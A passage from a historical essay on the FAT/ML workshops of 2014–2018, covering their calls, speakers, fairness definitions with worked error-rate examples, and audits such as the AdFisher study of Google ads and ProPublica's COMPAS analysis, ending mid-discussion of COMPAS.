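# The FAT/ML Workshops and the Parallel Track of Fairness and Accountability Research, 2014–2018

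## Background: the workshops, the safety meetings and the terms they used

Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) was a series of five yearly workshops from 2014 to 2018. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Computer scientists, lawyers and policy people came to the workshops to discuss the harm such software can do when it helps decide who gets a loan, a job or extra attention from the police. In February 2018 the series led to a separate conference, FAT* ("FAT star"), now called ACM FAccT.

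Over the same years, a separate set of meetings covered long-term safety, which concerns how to keep future, highly capable AI systems from causing large-scale or irreversible harm. The ethics–safety split is the separation between these two kinds of work in people, venues and priorities.

The main dates are:

- 12 December 2014, Montreal: first workshop, at the machine learning conference Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, which became NeurIPS in late 2018)
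- 11 July 2015, Lille: second workshop, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)
- 18 November 2016, New York: third workshop, alongside the Data Transparency Lab's conference
- 2017, Halifax: fourth workshop
- 23–24 February 2018, New York University: first FAT* conference
- 14–15 July 2018, Stockholm: fifth and last workshop, again at ICML

Most of these dates come from the organisers' notices. The Montreal date is from the abstract by Hardt and Barocas, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*; the Lille date is from a copy of the call on a Slovenian blog, Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015); the New York date is from FAT/ML's *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2016); and the dates of the two 2018 meetings are from the announcements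 by FAT* (2018) and FAT/ML (2018). The new conference therefore met about five months before the old series ended. It joined the ACM, a professional society for computing, in 2019 and took its present name just after the 2020 meeting, as an attendee noted in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020).

### What a workshop is

A big machine learning conference has a main track and, before or after it, a day or two of workshops, which work very differently. In its call for papers, NIPS (2014) described the main track as "a highly selective, single track meeting". Authors submitted papers of up to eight pages, and reviewers who did not know their names judged the work on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. The committee accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions, about one in four, according to the workshop book from NIPS (2014). The call listed ten technical areas, from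 learning theory to brain imaging, but not fairness. The list was open-ended, so papers on fairness were allowed, but they would not have obviously fit any of the listed areas.

For workshops, by contrast, a few researchers proposed a topic and a list of likely speakers, and the workshop chairs chose among the proposals. In its call for proposals, NIPS (2014) asked for "an informal forum" and encouraged open problems and controversial issues. It advised no more than 12 talks a day and preferred organisers who kept a good part of the time for discussion. ICML, the other big conference, had much the same rules. Under its *Call for Workshops* (2015), organisers controlled the format and content largely independently of the main conference. In the emailed version, ICML (2015) suggested using a workshop "to put a spotlight on a nascent topic".

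A workshop suits a new subject because its organisers need interesting questions and people willing to discuss them, but not yet a stock of finished results. They can invite a lawyer who would not write an eight-page NIPS paper. Authors risk little. In its later calls, FAT/ML asked for four-page papers and treated the proceedings as non-archival, so authors could still publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. The timing in 2014 also favoured a workshop. The White House report to which the first workshop responded came out on 1 May, about five weeks before the 6 June deadline for main-track papers and three months before the 2 August deadline for workshop proposals.

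A place on the workshop programme was modest recognition, though. FAT/ML was one of 37 workshops at NIPS that year, alongside meetings on Riemannian geometry and high-energy physics. Its acceptance shows that two workshop chairs thought the topic worth a one-day workshop, but is little evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

### The setting in 2014

Early in 2014 John Podesta, an adviser to President Obama, led a 90-day White House review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large and varied sets of records. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) describes the review as a scoping exercise, for which officials consulted academics, regulators, companies, advertisers, privacy advocates and civil rights groups. Five of the review's six recommendations dealt with privacy or data security, and the other dealt with discrimination.

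The full report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), gives a fair picture of the systems that worried people at the time. Credit scores were the oldest and the best regulated. American law gave consumers the right to see their score and correct errors in the file behind it, and it forbade the use of race, gender or religion in judging creditworthiness. But data brokers, firms that compile and sell records about consumers, had begun to offer many other scores and labels that those rules did not cover. They sorted people for advertisers into groups with names like "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and "Rural and Barely Making It". The review warned that a landlord or an employer might use such a product much as a bank uses a credit score, while the person it described had no right to see or contest it.

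Police forces in Los Angeles and Memphis were also experimenting with software to pick out "hotspots" where crime was likely. Chicago drew up a list of roughly 400 people whom its analysis marked as likely to be involved in violence. In Philadelphia, a program used about two dozen variables to predict which parolees would commit new crimes.

The review's clearest example in hiring was E-Verify, a database that American employers use to check that a new employee may legally work in the country. A 2009 evaluation found that the system at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens, though these rates later fell. Women who changed their names on marriage and people with several surnames also tended to run into more errors. The reviewers concluded that agencies should monitor outcomes even where no one means to discriminate. They also feared that firms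 could "digitally redline" people. Redlining was American banks' practice of drawing lines around neighbourhoods, often Black or immigrant ones, and refusing to lend inside them.

Moritz Hardt, then at IBM Research, and Solon Barocas, then at Princeton, based the first workshop on this review, which gave them an occasion and some official authority. After quoting its warnings, they wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call." They interpreted the call rather broadly. On discrimination, the review recommended that federal agencies, such as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, acquire enough technical expertise to find violations of the law. Its request for more research was less prominent, appearing in the chapter on private companies, and concerned ways to measure the harm that scores do. Hardt and Barocas turned this into a technical agenda of their own, with problems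 for machine learning researchers such as how to keep a system accurate while removing discriminatory bias.

### Research before 2014

Work on that agenda had begun earlier. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied rules that software extracts from databases and that a bank might use to approve or refuse credit. They showed that deleting sensitive columns, such as ethnicity, is not enough to prevent discrimination. If the people in a certain postcode are known to belong mostly to one minority, a rule that mentions only the postcode can have the same effect as a rule that mentions the minority. They formalised this link between harmless-looking and discriminatory rules and tested it on a German credit dataset. Three years later Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues (2011), in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, proposed an interdisciplinary roadmap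 for research. Its signatories included computer scientists from Pisa and Eindhoven and legal scholars from Bologna, Leiden and Rotterdam.

A second line of work came from theoretical computer science. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) began with a newspaper report about an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 groups, which a card company used to decide which credit card to show them. The paper proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone outside the company, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, would first set a distance between every two people for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. The system's treatment of two people could then differ by no more than that distance. For example, if two visitors are 0.1 apart and the first has a 60 percent chance of seeing the better card, the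 second must have a chance between 50 and 70 percent.

Dwork and colleagues also considered a simpler rule, statistical parity, which requires each group's share of the people selected to equal its share of the population. They judged it inadequate on its own, because a firm could meet it and still treat individuals badly, for instance by deliberately picking the wrong members of a minority. They admitted that their own rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to supply the distances, which turns much of the argument about what is fair into an argument about who is similar to whom.

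Researchers from both lines of work took part in FAT/ML. Hardt was one of its two founders. Salvatore Ruggieri, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, sat on the programme committee in 2016, when the organisers invited papers on new techniques for "discrimination-aware data mining". Research on the subject already existed but was scattered, and the workshops gave researchers a regular place to meet.

### The concern with advanced AI

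The other community, AI safety, worried about systems that did not yet exist. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. The book brought wide attention to a concern that a few researchers already held. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, give short histories of the two fields and conclude that they lack a common origin. In their telling, AI safety grew out of the old ambition to build human-like intelligence and the fear of losing control of it, while fair machine learning began in data mining and gained momentum from civil society investigations and anti-discrimination law. If that is right, "split" is a slightly misleading word for the early years, since it suggests that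 the two fields had once been together. Both fields did use workshops. Dean and colleagues found that as late as 2021 AI safety had no independent conference and relied partly on workshops at large AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML.

### Fairness, accountability and transparency

The organisers deliberately used the three words in their title loosely. The fullest statement is Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues' *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for software developers by thirteen authors, including Barocas and two other FAT/ML organisers. It leaves some terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles fit many settings.

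For the organisers, accountability includes an obligation to report, explain or justify automated decisions and to reduce the harm they do. They held that a person is always responsible and that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. Fairness means that decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects across groups such as races or sexes. Transparency is not one of their five principles, but two of the five cover most of it: people should be able to get an explanation in non-technical terms, and outsiders should be able to examine how the system behaves. The organisers did not assume that these goals always go together. In the 2016 call they asked whether a company could prove that an algorithm behaves properly without revealing it, which would be accountability without transparency.

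The guide also advises developers to compare the types of error their system makes in different groups. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "likely to default on a loan" and "likely to repay". In a fictional example, a lender runs this kind of classifier on 100 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and then lends to all of them to check its predictions.

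| | Group A (50 people) | Group B (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted | 20 | 8 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 5 | 2 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted | 5 | 2 |
| Not flagged, and repaid | 20 | 38 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case default. It is 50 percent in group A (25 out of 50) and 20 percent in group B (10 out of 50).

The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid whom the classifier wrongly flagged. It is 5 out of 25 in group A, or 20 percent, and 2 out of 40 in group B, or 5 percent. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the classifier missed. It is 20 percent in both groups, 5 out of 25 in group A and 2 out of 10 in group B.

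Predictive parity requires that flagged people default at the same rate in each group. Of the 25 people flagged in group A, 20 defaulted, and of the 10 flagged in group B, 8 did. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so a flag is equally reliable for each and the classifier satisfies predictive parity.

Among people who would have repaid, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Both calculations are correct, so the lender can cite the 80 percent to call the system fair, and a reliable borrower in group A can cite the false positive rates to call it unfair.

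### What kinds of evidence there are

The programmes and calls for papers are the most reliable source for the history of this community. They record dates, names and questions, and they help in checking later accounts. Dean and colleagues, for example, describe FAT/ML as an ICML workshop and date the conference to 2017, but the series began at NIPS and the conference first met in February 2018. Programmes show only what was planned, however, so an account of what happened at the meetings has to come from people who attended.

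Their memories are also limited as evidence. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil sat on the closing panel in Montreal and described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She was delighted to find people from law, computer science and policy in one place, and recalled that when she took up these questions in 2011 nobody else, as far as she knew, was thinking about them. However, the paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had appeared in 2008. O'Neil's post is good evidence of how isolated someone working in industry could feel, but weak evidence about the state of research. The same caution applies to what people in one camp later said about the other.

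The community's own output is a different sort of evidence. An audit tests a system from outside with chosen inputs or examines its recorded outputs. It can establish that the system treated people differently at a particular time. After a talk on Google's advertisements, O'Neil raised the main worry about audits, which is that Google changes its algorithm constantly, so the same test might give a different result an hour later. A theorem does not go out of date in this way, but it holds only for the definition of fairness it starts from, and it cannot establish whether a court or a rejected applicant should accept that definition. Technical and legal proposals show what people thought possible or desirable, but not whether anyone adopted them.

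Evidence on the ethics–safety split also includes surveys, citation counts and co-authorship studies. These cover far more people than any collection of quotations, but they depend on how the researcher assigns people to camps. Figures that include the years after 2018 may reflect a division that hardened only later.

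## The five workshops in their own documents

### Montreal, 2014

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran the first workshop on Friday 12 December 2014, from 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., on the fifth floor of Montreal's convention centre. Two versions of their abstract survive. The one in the workshop book from NIPS (2014) begins "We propose an interdisciplinary workshop on fairness in machine learning", so it is probably close to what they sent the workshop chairs. Its main borrowing from the White House review is the warning about unintended discrimination. In the version on the conference website, Hardt and Barocas put accountability and transparency beside fairness in the first sentence and added the review's warning about an "opaque decision-making environment" that threatens people's autonomy. Both versions had fairness, accountability and transparency in the title, but the emphasis seems to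 have widened from discrimination to include secrecy as they prepared the workshop.

Both versions put the same questions to machine learning researchers:

- How can a classifier be accurate without discriminatory bias, and what would be a meaningful formal definition of fairness?
- How can designers build classifiers that capture complicated patterns and are still easy to interpret?
- Can a classifier stay accurate once the public can see which signals it relies on?
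- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

The third question is less obvious. Suppose a lender's software finds that applicants who fill in the form in capital letters default more often. If the lender publishes this, applicants will switch to lower case, and the software will become less accurate because capital letters will no longer help it separate good borrowers from bad ones.

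Hardt and Barocas presented all this both as constraints on machine learning in practice and as a source of problems that had "novel computational solutions". The second description suited NIPS attendees interested in technical problems. Their confirmed speakers and panellists came from a wider range of fields, including information security, policy and law.

Cathy O'Neil's post on mathbabe covers most of the day. Because of two cancelled flights, she missed the introduction and the first two talks, and arrived midway through the one by Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Wallach had moved into computational social science, the study of society through large digital datasets. According to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), she built the talk around data, questions, models and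 findings. On fairness, she argued that a large dataset contains many smaller ones, and that patterns that hold on average may not hold within them.

An invented example shows why this matters. A program that gives the right answer for 98 percent of 900 people in a majority and 68 percent of 100 people in a minority is right 95 percent of the time overall. An engineer who looks only at the overall figure will be satisfied, although the program is wrong for almost a third of the minority.

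Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted how widely it would spread. Technology companies such as Bell Labs and Microsoft had long employed social scientists, she wrote, but finance companies had not and showed no sign of starting. This is a serious objection because lending was one of the areas that worried people most. Wallach also divided models into predictive, explanatory and exploratory ones. O'Neil found the division useful but thought many models would fit more than one category. A film recommendation program, for example, predicts what people will watch, but it is often based on the assumption that their tastes vary along a few consistent dimensions.

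The next three talks were technical. Michael Tschantz reported experiments he had run with Anupam Datta on Google's advertisements. Sorelle Friedler presented a method, developed with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, for dealing with information about race or sex that remains in other data. After lunch, Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed using cryptography to prove that an institution had applied the same algorithm to everyone.

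David Robinson and Harlan Yu then led a session on their work in Washington, where they advised civil rights groups and policymakers. O'Neil credited them with an important part in the White House review and in drafting a set of civil rights principles for big data. Much of the discussion was about what policymakers understand and how to talk to them. People at the session had noticed that witnesses before congressional subcommittees bring cherry-picked examples, and they decided to look for some of their own. O'Neil admitted that this "sounds bad" but argued that people respond to stories about innocent victims. The plan was a sensible way to persuade a subcommittee, but it would not show how common the harm was, which several of the day's technical speakers were trying to measure.

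The closing panelists were O'Neil, Rayid Ghani of the University of Chicago and Foster Provost of New York University. Four days earlier, in mathbabe's *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014), O'Neil wrote that she expected the panel to discuss data-driven projects and decisions in which fairness, accountability or transparency had played a part, or should have. Ghani described a system to help teachers see which students were at risk of dropping out, and discussed how open it could or should be. Provost described an algorithm that explains the decisions of another, more complicated one. If a program had predicted from someone's Facebook "likes" that he was gay, Provost's algorithm would list the likes that had contributed most to the prediction.

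O'Neil talked about the book she was writing, which led to an argument over whether credit scoring models should be open source, so that anyone could read the code. She recorded that people asked what openness would mean in practice, what feedback loops it would start and who would benefit, but not who took which side. This was the organisers' third question again, applied to a system that affects almost every adult in America. Borrowers could use a published model to fix a real weakness, such as an unpaid bill, or merely to raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy. The people with the time and advice to do either may not be those the existing system treats worst.

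O'Neil gave no attendance figure, only the observation that there were "tons of nerds".

### Lille, 2015

The second workshop met on Saturday 11 July 2015 as one of 20 workshops at ICML in Lille. Friedler, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach joined Hardt and Barocas as organisers. All five had spoken at the first workshop in Montreal or helped to produce work that a colleague presented there.

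The call, which Podatkovje reposted, kept the questions about accuracy, bias and formal definitions. The organisers dropped the two about public scrutiny and compliance testing, and added others about explanation, such as how best to represent the way a model reached a particular result. Another new question was about checking whether software treats ethnic groups differently. A company needs to know its customers' ethnicity to do this, but laws and privacy worries often discourage it from collecting that information. The organisers also asked what ethical obligations machine learning researchers have when their models affect real people. Authors had until 1 May to submit papers and were to hear back by 10 May.

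Judging by the conference booklet, ICML's *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015), this meeting was more international and more narrowly technical than the first. The booklet lists twelve invited speakers. Seven worked at European institutions, three at American ones and two in Japan, whereas the people O'Neil named in Montreal worked in the United States. Several of the speakers came from data mining, including Salvatore Ruggieri of Pisa, whose work on discrimination went back to 2008. None is listed with a law school, a policy organisation or a civil rights group.

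The booklet's list of twelve "invited" speakers probably includes authors of accepted papers as well as guests, so there may have been fewer than twelve talks. Four of the twelve, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi, wrote a single paper together and presented it in Lille, according to the publication list in *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany. This also weakens the contrast with Montreal, because a list made up partly of paper authors would naturally lean towards people who write technical papers.

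### New York, 2016

The workshop met in New York on 18 November 2016, alongside two other events: the Data Transparency Lab's conference, which was not an academic meeting, and the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT), held at Columbia University on 19 November.

One of DAT's two organisers described how DAT and FAT/ML divided the work in *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. FAT/ML developed techniques for system builders to make their systems fairer and more accountable, while DAT's participants analysed systems that other people had already built, usually from the outside. The three events ran one after another so that people could attend all of them. DAT's programme committee covered internet measurement, privacy and security, human-computer interaction, law and media studies,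 among other fields. Its organisers also changed the usual format, planning for commenters and participants to do most of the talking about each paper instead of its authors.

FAT/ML's organisers also wanted outside testing, so the contrast with DAT was slightly overstated. In their *Call for Papers* (2016), they particularly welcomed work that would connect with studies of systems "in the wild". They also brought back the Montreal question about compliance testing and added one about how to probe an algorithm reliably without seeing its code.

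There were 15 questions, up from six in 2015, under the headings of fairness, accountability and transparency. The most striking additions concerned authority. Are legal definitions of fairness sufficient, and can anyone translate them into an algorithm? Who decides what counts as fair once fairness becomes a goal for a machine? Are there dangers in treating fairness as a computational problem at all? The organisers also asked for definitions that went beyond the "80% rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Under this rule, an employer comes under suspicion if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another. An employer that hires half of the men who apply, for instance, should hire at least 40 percent of the women.

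Scheidegger was no longer among the organisers. Four of the remaining six now worked for companies: Barocas and Wallach at Microsoft, Hardt at Google and Kroll at the internet firm CloudFlare. In 2015, only Hardt and Wallach had worked for companies. The call shows little sign that this change made the questions gentler, and the 2016 organisers were more openly doubtful about technical answers than those of 2015. The programme committee, which had 13 members when the call went out, also included people from outside universities and companies. Kristian Lum worked for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and Robinson, who had led the civil rights session in Montreal, worked for Upturn.

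The organisers planned invited talks, invited panels and contributed talks. The MPI-SWS group had two papers there, one about unequal error rates between groups and the other about detecting from outside when a company has changed the policy behind its software. The second paper addresses O'Neil's worry about auditing software that keeps changing.

### Halifax, 2017

The fourth workshop took place in August 2017 in Halifax, Nova Scotia, at KDD, the largest conference on data mining. VideoLectures' *KDD 2017 Workshops* (2017), a collection of recordings that the site dates to 14 August, includes ten talks from the workshop, totalling about four and a half hours. Two are much longer than the others and were probably the invited talks. Rich Caruana spoke for 65 minutes against "black-box" models, whose workings people cannot follow. Margaret Mitchell spoke for 47 minutes on the seen and unseen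 influences on knowledge in AI systems.

The other eight talks ran for about 20 minutes each, and their subjects were more varied than in Lille. Flavio Chierichetti extended fairness to clustering, in which a program sorts cases into groups that nobody has defined beforehand, and Goran Radanovic extended it to bandits, programs that learn by trying out options and observing the results. Others started from a social setting. Friedler spoke on feedback loops in predictive policing, Lily Hu on fairness in the labour market, Michael Veale on how transparency and opacity work in real applications, and Brendan O'Connor on racial disparity in software that processes language. The recordings may be incomplete, because they don't include a second Halifax paper that MPI-SWS lists for its researchers, on fairness, diversity and randomness.

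In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) answered the 2016 question about who decides. They argued that the field should adopt a normative definition of fairness, one about what ought to count as fair. They reviewed the existing technical work in that light and suggested ways to involve a broader community in the decision. Michael Skirpan's talk is the most watched of the ten, with 2,802 views against 1,412 for Caruana's, but those views built up online after the event and are weak evidence of how the Halifax audience received it.

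By this time the subject had also reached the host conference's main programme. Cynthia Dwork, first author of *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a keynote called "What's Fair?", which dblp's *23rd KDD 2017* (2017) lists as the first talk in the proceedings. ACM's publicity piece *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017) put algorithmic transparency among the conference's leading themes.

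### Stockholm, 2018

The last workshop ran on 14 and 15 July 2018 in Stockholm, alongside ICML. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in the same city, and the schedule in its *Workshops* covers a shared programme of 65 workshops. The schedule lists FAT/ML as part of a "federation" with three workshops on making AI systems interpretable or explainable. In Montreal, FAT/ML had been the only workshop with fairness or transparency in its title.

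In the 2018 call, FAT/ML placed "a special emphasis on causal inference", the study of what would happen if somebody changed something. The organisers complained that machine learning concentrates on prediction and therefore often fails to produce recommendations that people can act on. The lender's software, for example, may find that applicants with a landline default less often. The prediction could be sound, but advising a rejected applicant to install a landline would be useless if the phone has no effect on the ability to repay.

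Causal questions matter for fairness too. A gap between two groups in loan approvals might come from the lender's rule, from differences in income, or from earlier discrimination that produced those differences. The approval figures alone don't show which of these caused the gap, and each calls for a different remedy. FAT/ML shared this interest with another workshop in Stockholm that weekend, which was devoted entirely to causal inference in machine learning.

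The organisers also emphasised biased data. Earlier calls had mostly been about how to build a fair model from existing data. In 2018 the organisers added the question of whether better ways of collecting data could limit the bias.

### How the questions changed

The table compares the abstract of 2014 with the calls of 2015, 2016 and 2018.

| Theme | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
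| Bias | Eliminate it and stay accurate | Prevent it and stay accurate | Handle bias in training data | Measure it, correct it, collect better data |
| Definition of fairness | Find meaningful formal properties | Same | Is the law enough? Who decides? | How do formal criteria trade off? Who should decide? |
| Explanation | Build interpretable classifiers | Show how a model reached a result | Manage complexity, give explanations | Same, without revealing private data |
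| Outside testing | Test compliance with a policy | Not listed | Same as 2014, and probe hidden algorithms | Same, and ask what evidence would satisfy an outsider |
| Gaming of public signals | Stay accurate under scrutiny | Not listed | Use signals that are costly to fake | Same |
| Causes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Find causes, design interventions |

The largest change came between 2015 and 2016. In the first two years the organisers mostly asked how to define and achieve fairness. From 2016 they also asked who has the right to define it and whether computation is the proper tool. The 2018 question about trade-offs is a further shift, because it implies that there are several reasonable criteria and that a system may have to give up one to satisfy another.

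The workshop's stated purpose changed much less. In 2016 the aim was to address these issues with "computationally rigorous methods", and in 2018 in ways that were "computationally rigorous and scientifically defensible". The organisers invited doubts about technical solutions, although the purpose of the meeting was to find such solutions. The calls also addressed a broader community over time, moving from members of the computer science and machine learning community in 2014 to "researchers and practitioners" by 2016, and adding policymakers in 2018.

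It is harder to tell whether the attendees changed to match, because the calls and programmes record only what the organisers wanted and accepted. None of these documents gives the number of submissions or describes a rejected paper. The Lille programme would look the same whether the organisers rejected legal papers or lawyers submitted none. Conversations between sessions, where a lawyer and an engineer might have changed each other's minds, are recorded only where someone like O'Neil wrote about them.

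### Where the papers went

The MPI-SWS list makes it possible to follow what became of one group's five papers from the non-archival workshops. Three of them went on to major conferences:

- The paper on building fairness constraints into classifiers, from Lille in July 2015, came out in April 2017 at a conference on AI and statistics.
- The paper on unequal error rates, from New York in November 2016, came out in April 2017 at the World Wide Web Conference, where it received an honourable mention for best paper.
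- The paper on fairness based on people's preferences, from Halifax in August 2017, came out that December at NIPS.

The wait fell from 21 months to five and then to four. This is consistent with the bigger conferences becoming more receptive to the subject, but one group's success is weak evidence of that. Its members may have become better known, or may have brought more finished work to the later workshops. The list does show that by the end of 2017 a paper first presented at FAT/ML could pass NIPS's main review.

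### The choice of hosts

Four of the five meetings took place beside machine learning or data mining conferences, and the fifth, in New York, was hosted by a transparency event. The calls give no reason for these choices, and no known account from an organiser does either. The CITP post comes closest, but its author was organising the neighbouring workshop and was explaining why people should attend all three events, not how FAT/ML came to be held there.

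It still made sense to hold most of the workshops at large conferences. Hardt and Barocas had addressed their questions to "the machine learning community", and the simplest way to reach it was to go where it already met. A large conference also supplied a room and an audience. KDD also suited the subject because data mining researchers had been working on discrimination for about nine years by then.

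The organisers may have chosen New York for several reasons. The neighbouring events matched their interest in testing real systems. Barocas and Wallach both worked in the city, while NIPS met that year in Barcelona. A conference may also have turned down a proposal, which its programme would not show. NIPS was still open to the subject. In December 2016 it held a symposium on machine learning and the law, where the MPI-SWS group won an award for a paper on fairness.

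The choice of host conference probably affected who came. A machine learning researcher might already be in Lille or Halifax for the main conference and could stay for the workshop, but a lawyer or campaigner would have had to make the trip for a single day.

### The sister workshops

As FAT/ML moved between conferences, researchers in neighbouring fields set up similar meetings, such as DAT, at their own. Web researchers held another, FATWEB, in Perth in April 2017. In *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web*, its organisers strongly encouraged people from outside computer science to submit papers. Like FAT/ML, they asked for short, anonymous papers and did not publish them in an archive.

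RecSys' *Workshop on Responsible Recommendation* records that Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University and Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research held another workshop, FATREC, on 31 August 2017 at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. These programs suggest films, products or news. FATREC's announcement named FAT/ML as its model because FAT/ML had already drawn attention to fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

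The series also became a reference point for work on broader questions. In 2018, the organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* described their workshop as a complement to "the FATML proposal", which they saw as more focused on fairness and transparency.

Because of the sister workshops, people working on the same problems were meeting separately by 2017, at conferences on machine learning, the web, recommendation and language. When the organisers of FAT* launched the conference in February 2018, they described it as building on the success of FAT/ML, DAT, the workshops on recommender systems and on ethics in language processing, "and others".

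## Audits, experiments and simulations of systems in use

FAT/ML's organisers kept asking how to test a system without seeing its code. Between 2014 and 2018 a handful of studies showed practical ways to do this and supplied most of the cases that people in this community argued about. Michael Tschantz presented one of the earliest, his experiments on Google's advertisements, in Montreal.

### Google's job advertisements

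Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested whether Google showed women and men different advertisements. They wrote a program, AdFisher, that opened browsers with no history on a single machine and made each one act like a new user. AdFisher set half the browsers to female and half to male on Google's Ad Settings page, where people could see and edit what Google had inferred about them. Real women and men would have been hard to compare because they also differ in their browsing histories, locations and computers.

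In the main experiment in May 2014, every browser then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected text advertisements from the Times of India's site. The researchers' equipment could run only ten browsers at once, so AdFisher worked through 100 batches of ten and randomly chose five in each batch to set as female. Advertisements change from hour to hour, and even browsers running side by side differ slightly in their timing, but random assignment prevents these differences from consistently favouring one sex.

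AdFisher trained a classifier on 900 of the browsers to predict a browser's stated gender from its advertisements, then tested it on the other 100. The classifier was right 93 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. AdFisher then ran a permutation test to check whether this could be luck. If gender made no difference to the advertisements, the labels "female" and "male" would be arbitrary, and the real labels should match the predictions no better than most reshuffled ones. In one batch of ten browsers, there are 252 ways to label five as female. If the real labels matched the predictions better than all the other 251, the probability of that happening by luck would be 1 in 252, or 0.4 percent. Ten batches have too many combinations to try, so AdFisher sampled a million of them. After a correction for running five experiments on gender, the probability was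 below 0.00005.

The advertisements that best identified the male group came from a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female ones.

The other four gender experiments found no significant difference. In one of them, the browsers did not visit the employment sites. The other three took place in July, and when the researchers repeated the original set-up that month, the coaching service's advertisements fell from 2,170 showings to 48. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few to establish anything. The study's own data therefore supported Cathy O'Neil's objection, made after the Montreal talk, that Google's system changes constantly. The original result is solid for one advertiser, on one news site, in one month. Datta and colleagues did not claim that it was typical of what real users see, and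 a browser with no history and its gender set to female is a poor stand-in for a woman looking for work.

The researchers also could not say who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to favour men, which Google's policies allowed. Google's software might have learned that men click on such advertisements more often. Or the two might have interacted with other advertisers' bids in a way nobody intended. Only someone with access to Google's and the advertiser's records could tell these causes apart, because they would all look the same from a browser. The researchers held that no experiment can prove a moral claim, but they personally thought the outcome unjust whatever its cause, since it could widen the pay gap.

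The result on transparency was less ambiguous. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, while the other browsers received none. Yet the Ad Settings page, which was meant to tell users what Google had inferred about them, listed nothing for either group. The difference in advertisements was still significant in three later runs, including one on another newspaper's site, so it was more robust than the finding about gender. The researchers suspected that the cause was "remarketing", in which a company pays to show advertisements to people who have visited its site.

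### The COMPAS risk score

The community's best-known case came from journalists outside the workshops. On 23 May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The reporters explained their method in a separate article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Their way of comparing errors came from research on prisons and probation. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had studied 532 men on a work-release programme and found that a different risk score wrongly rated 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 percent of white men.

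ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new offences within two years that led to a jail booking. They had enough follow-up on 7,214 people to compare errors. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged, because the vendor had advised agencies in its guide that medium and high scores deserved more attention.

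| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged.

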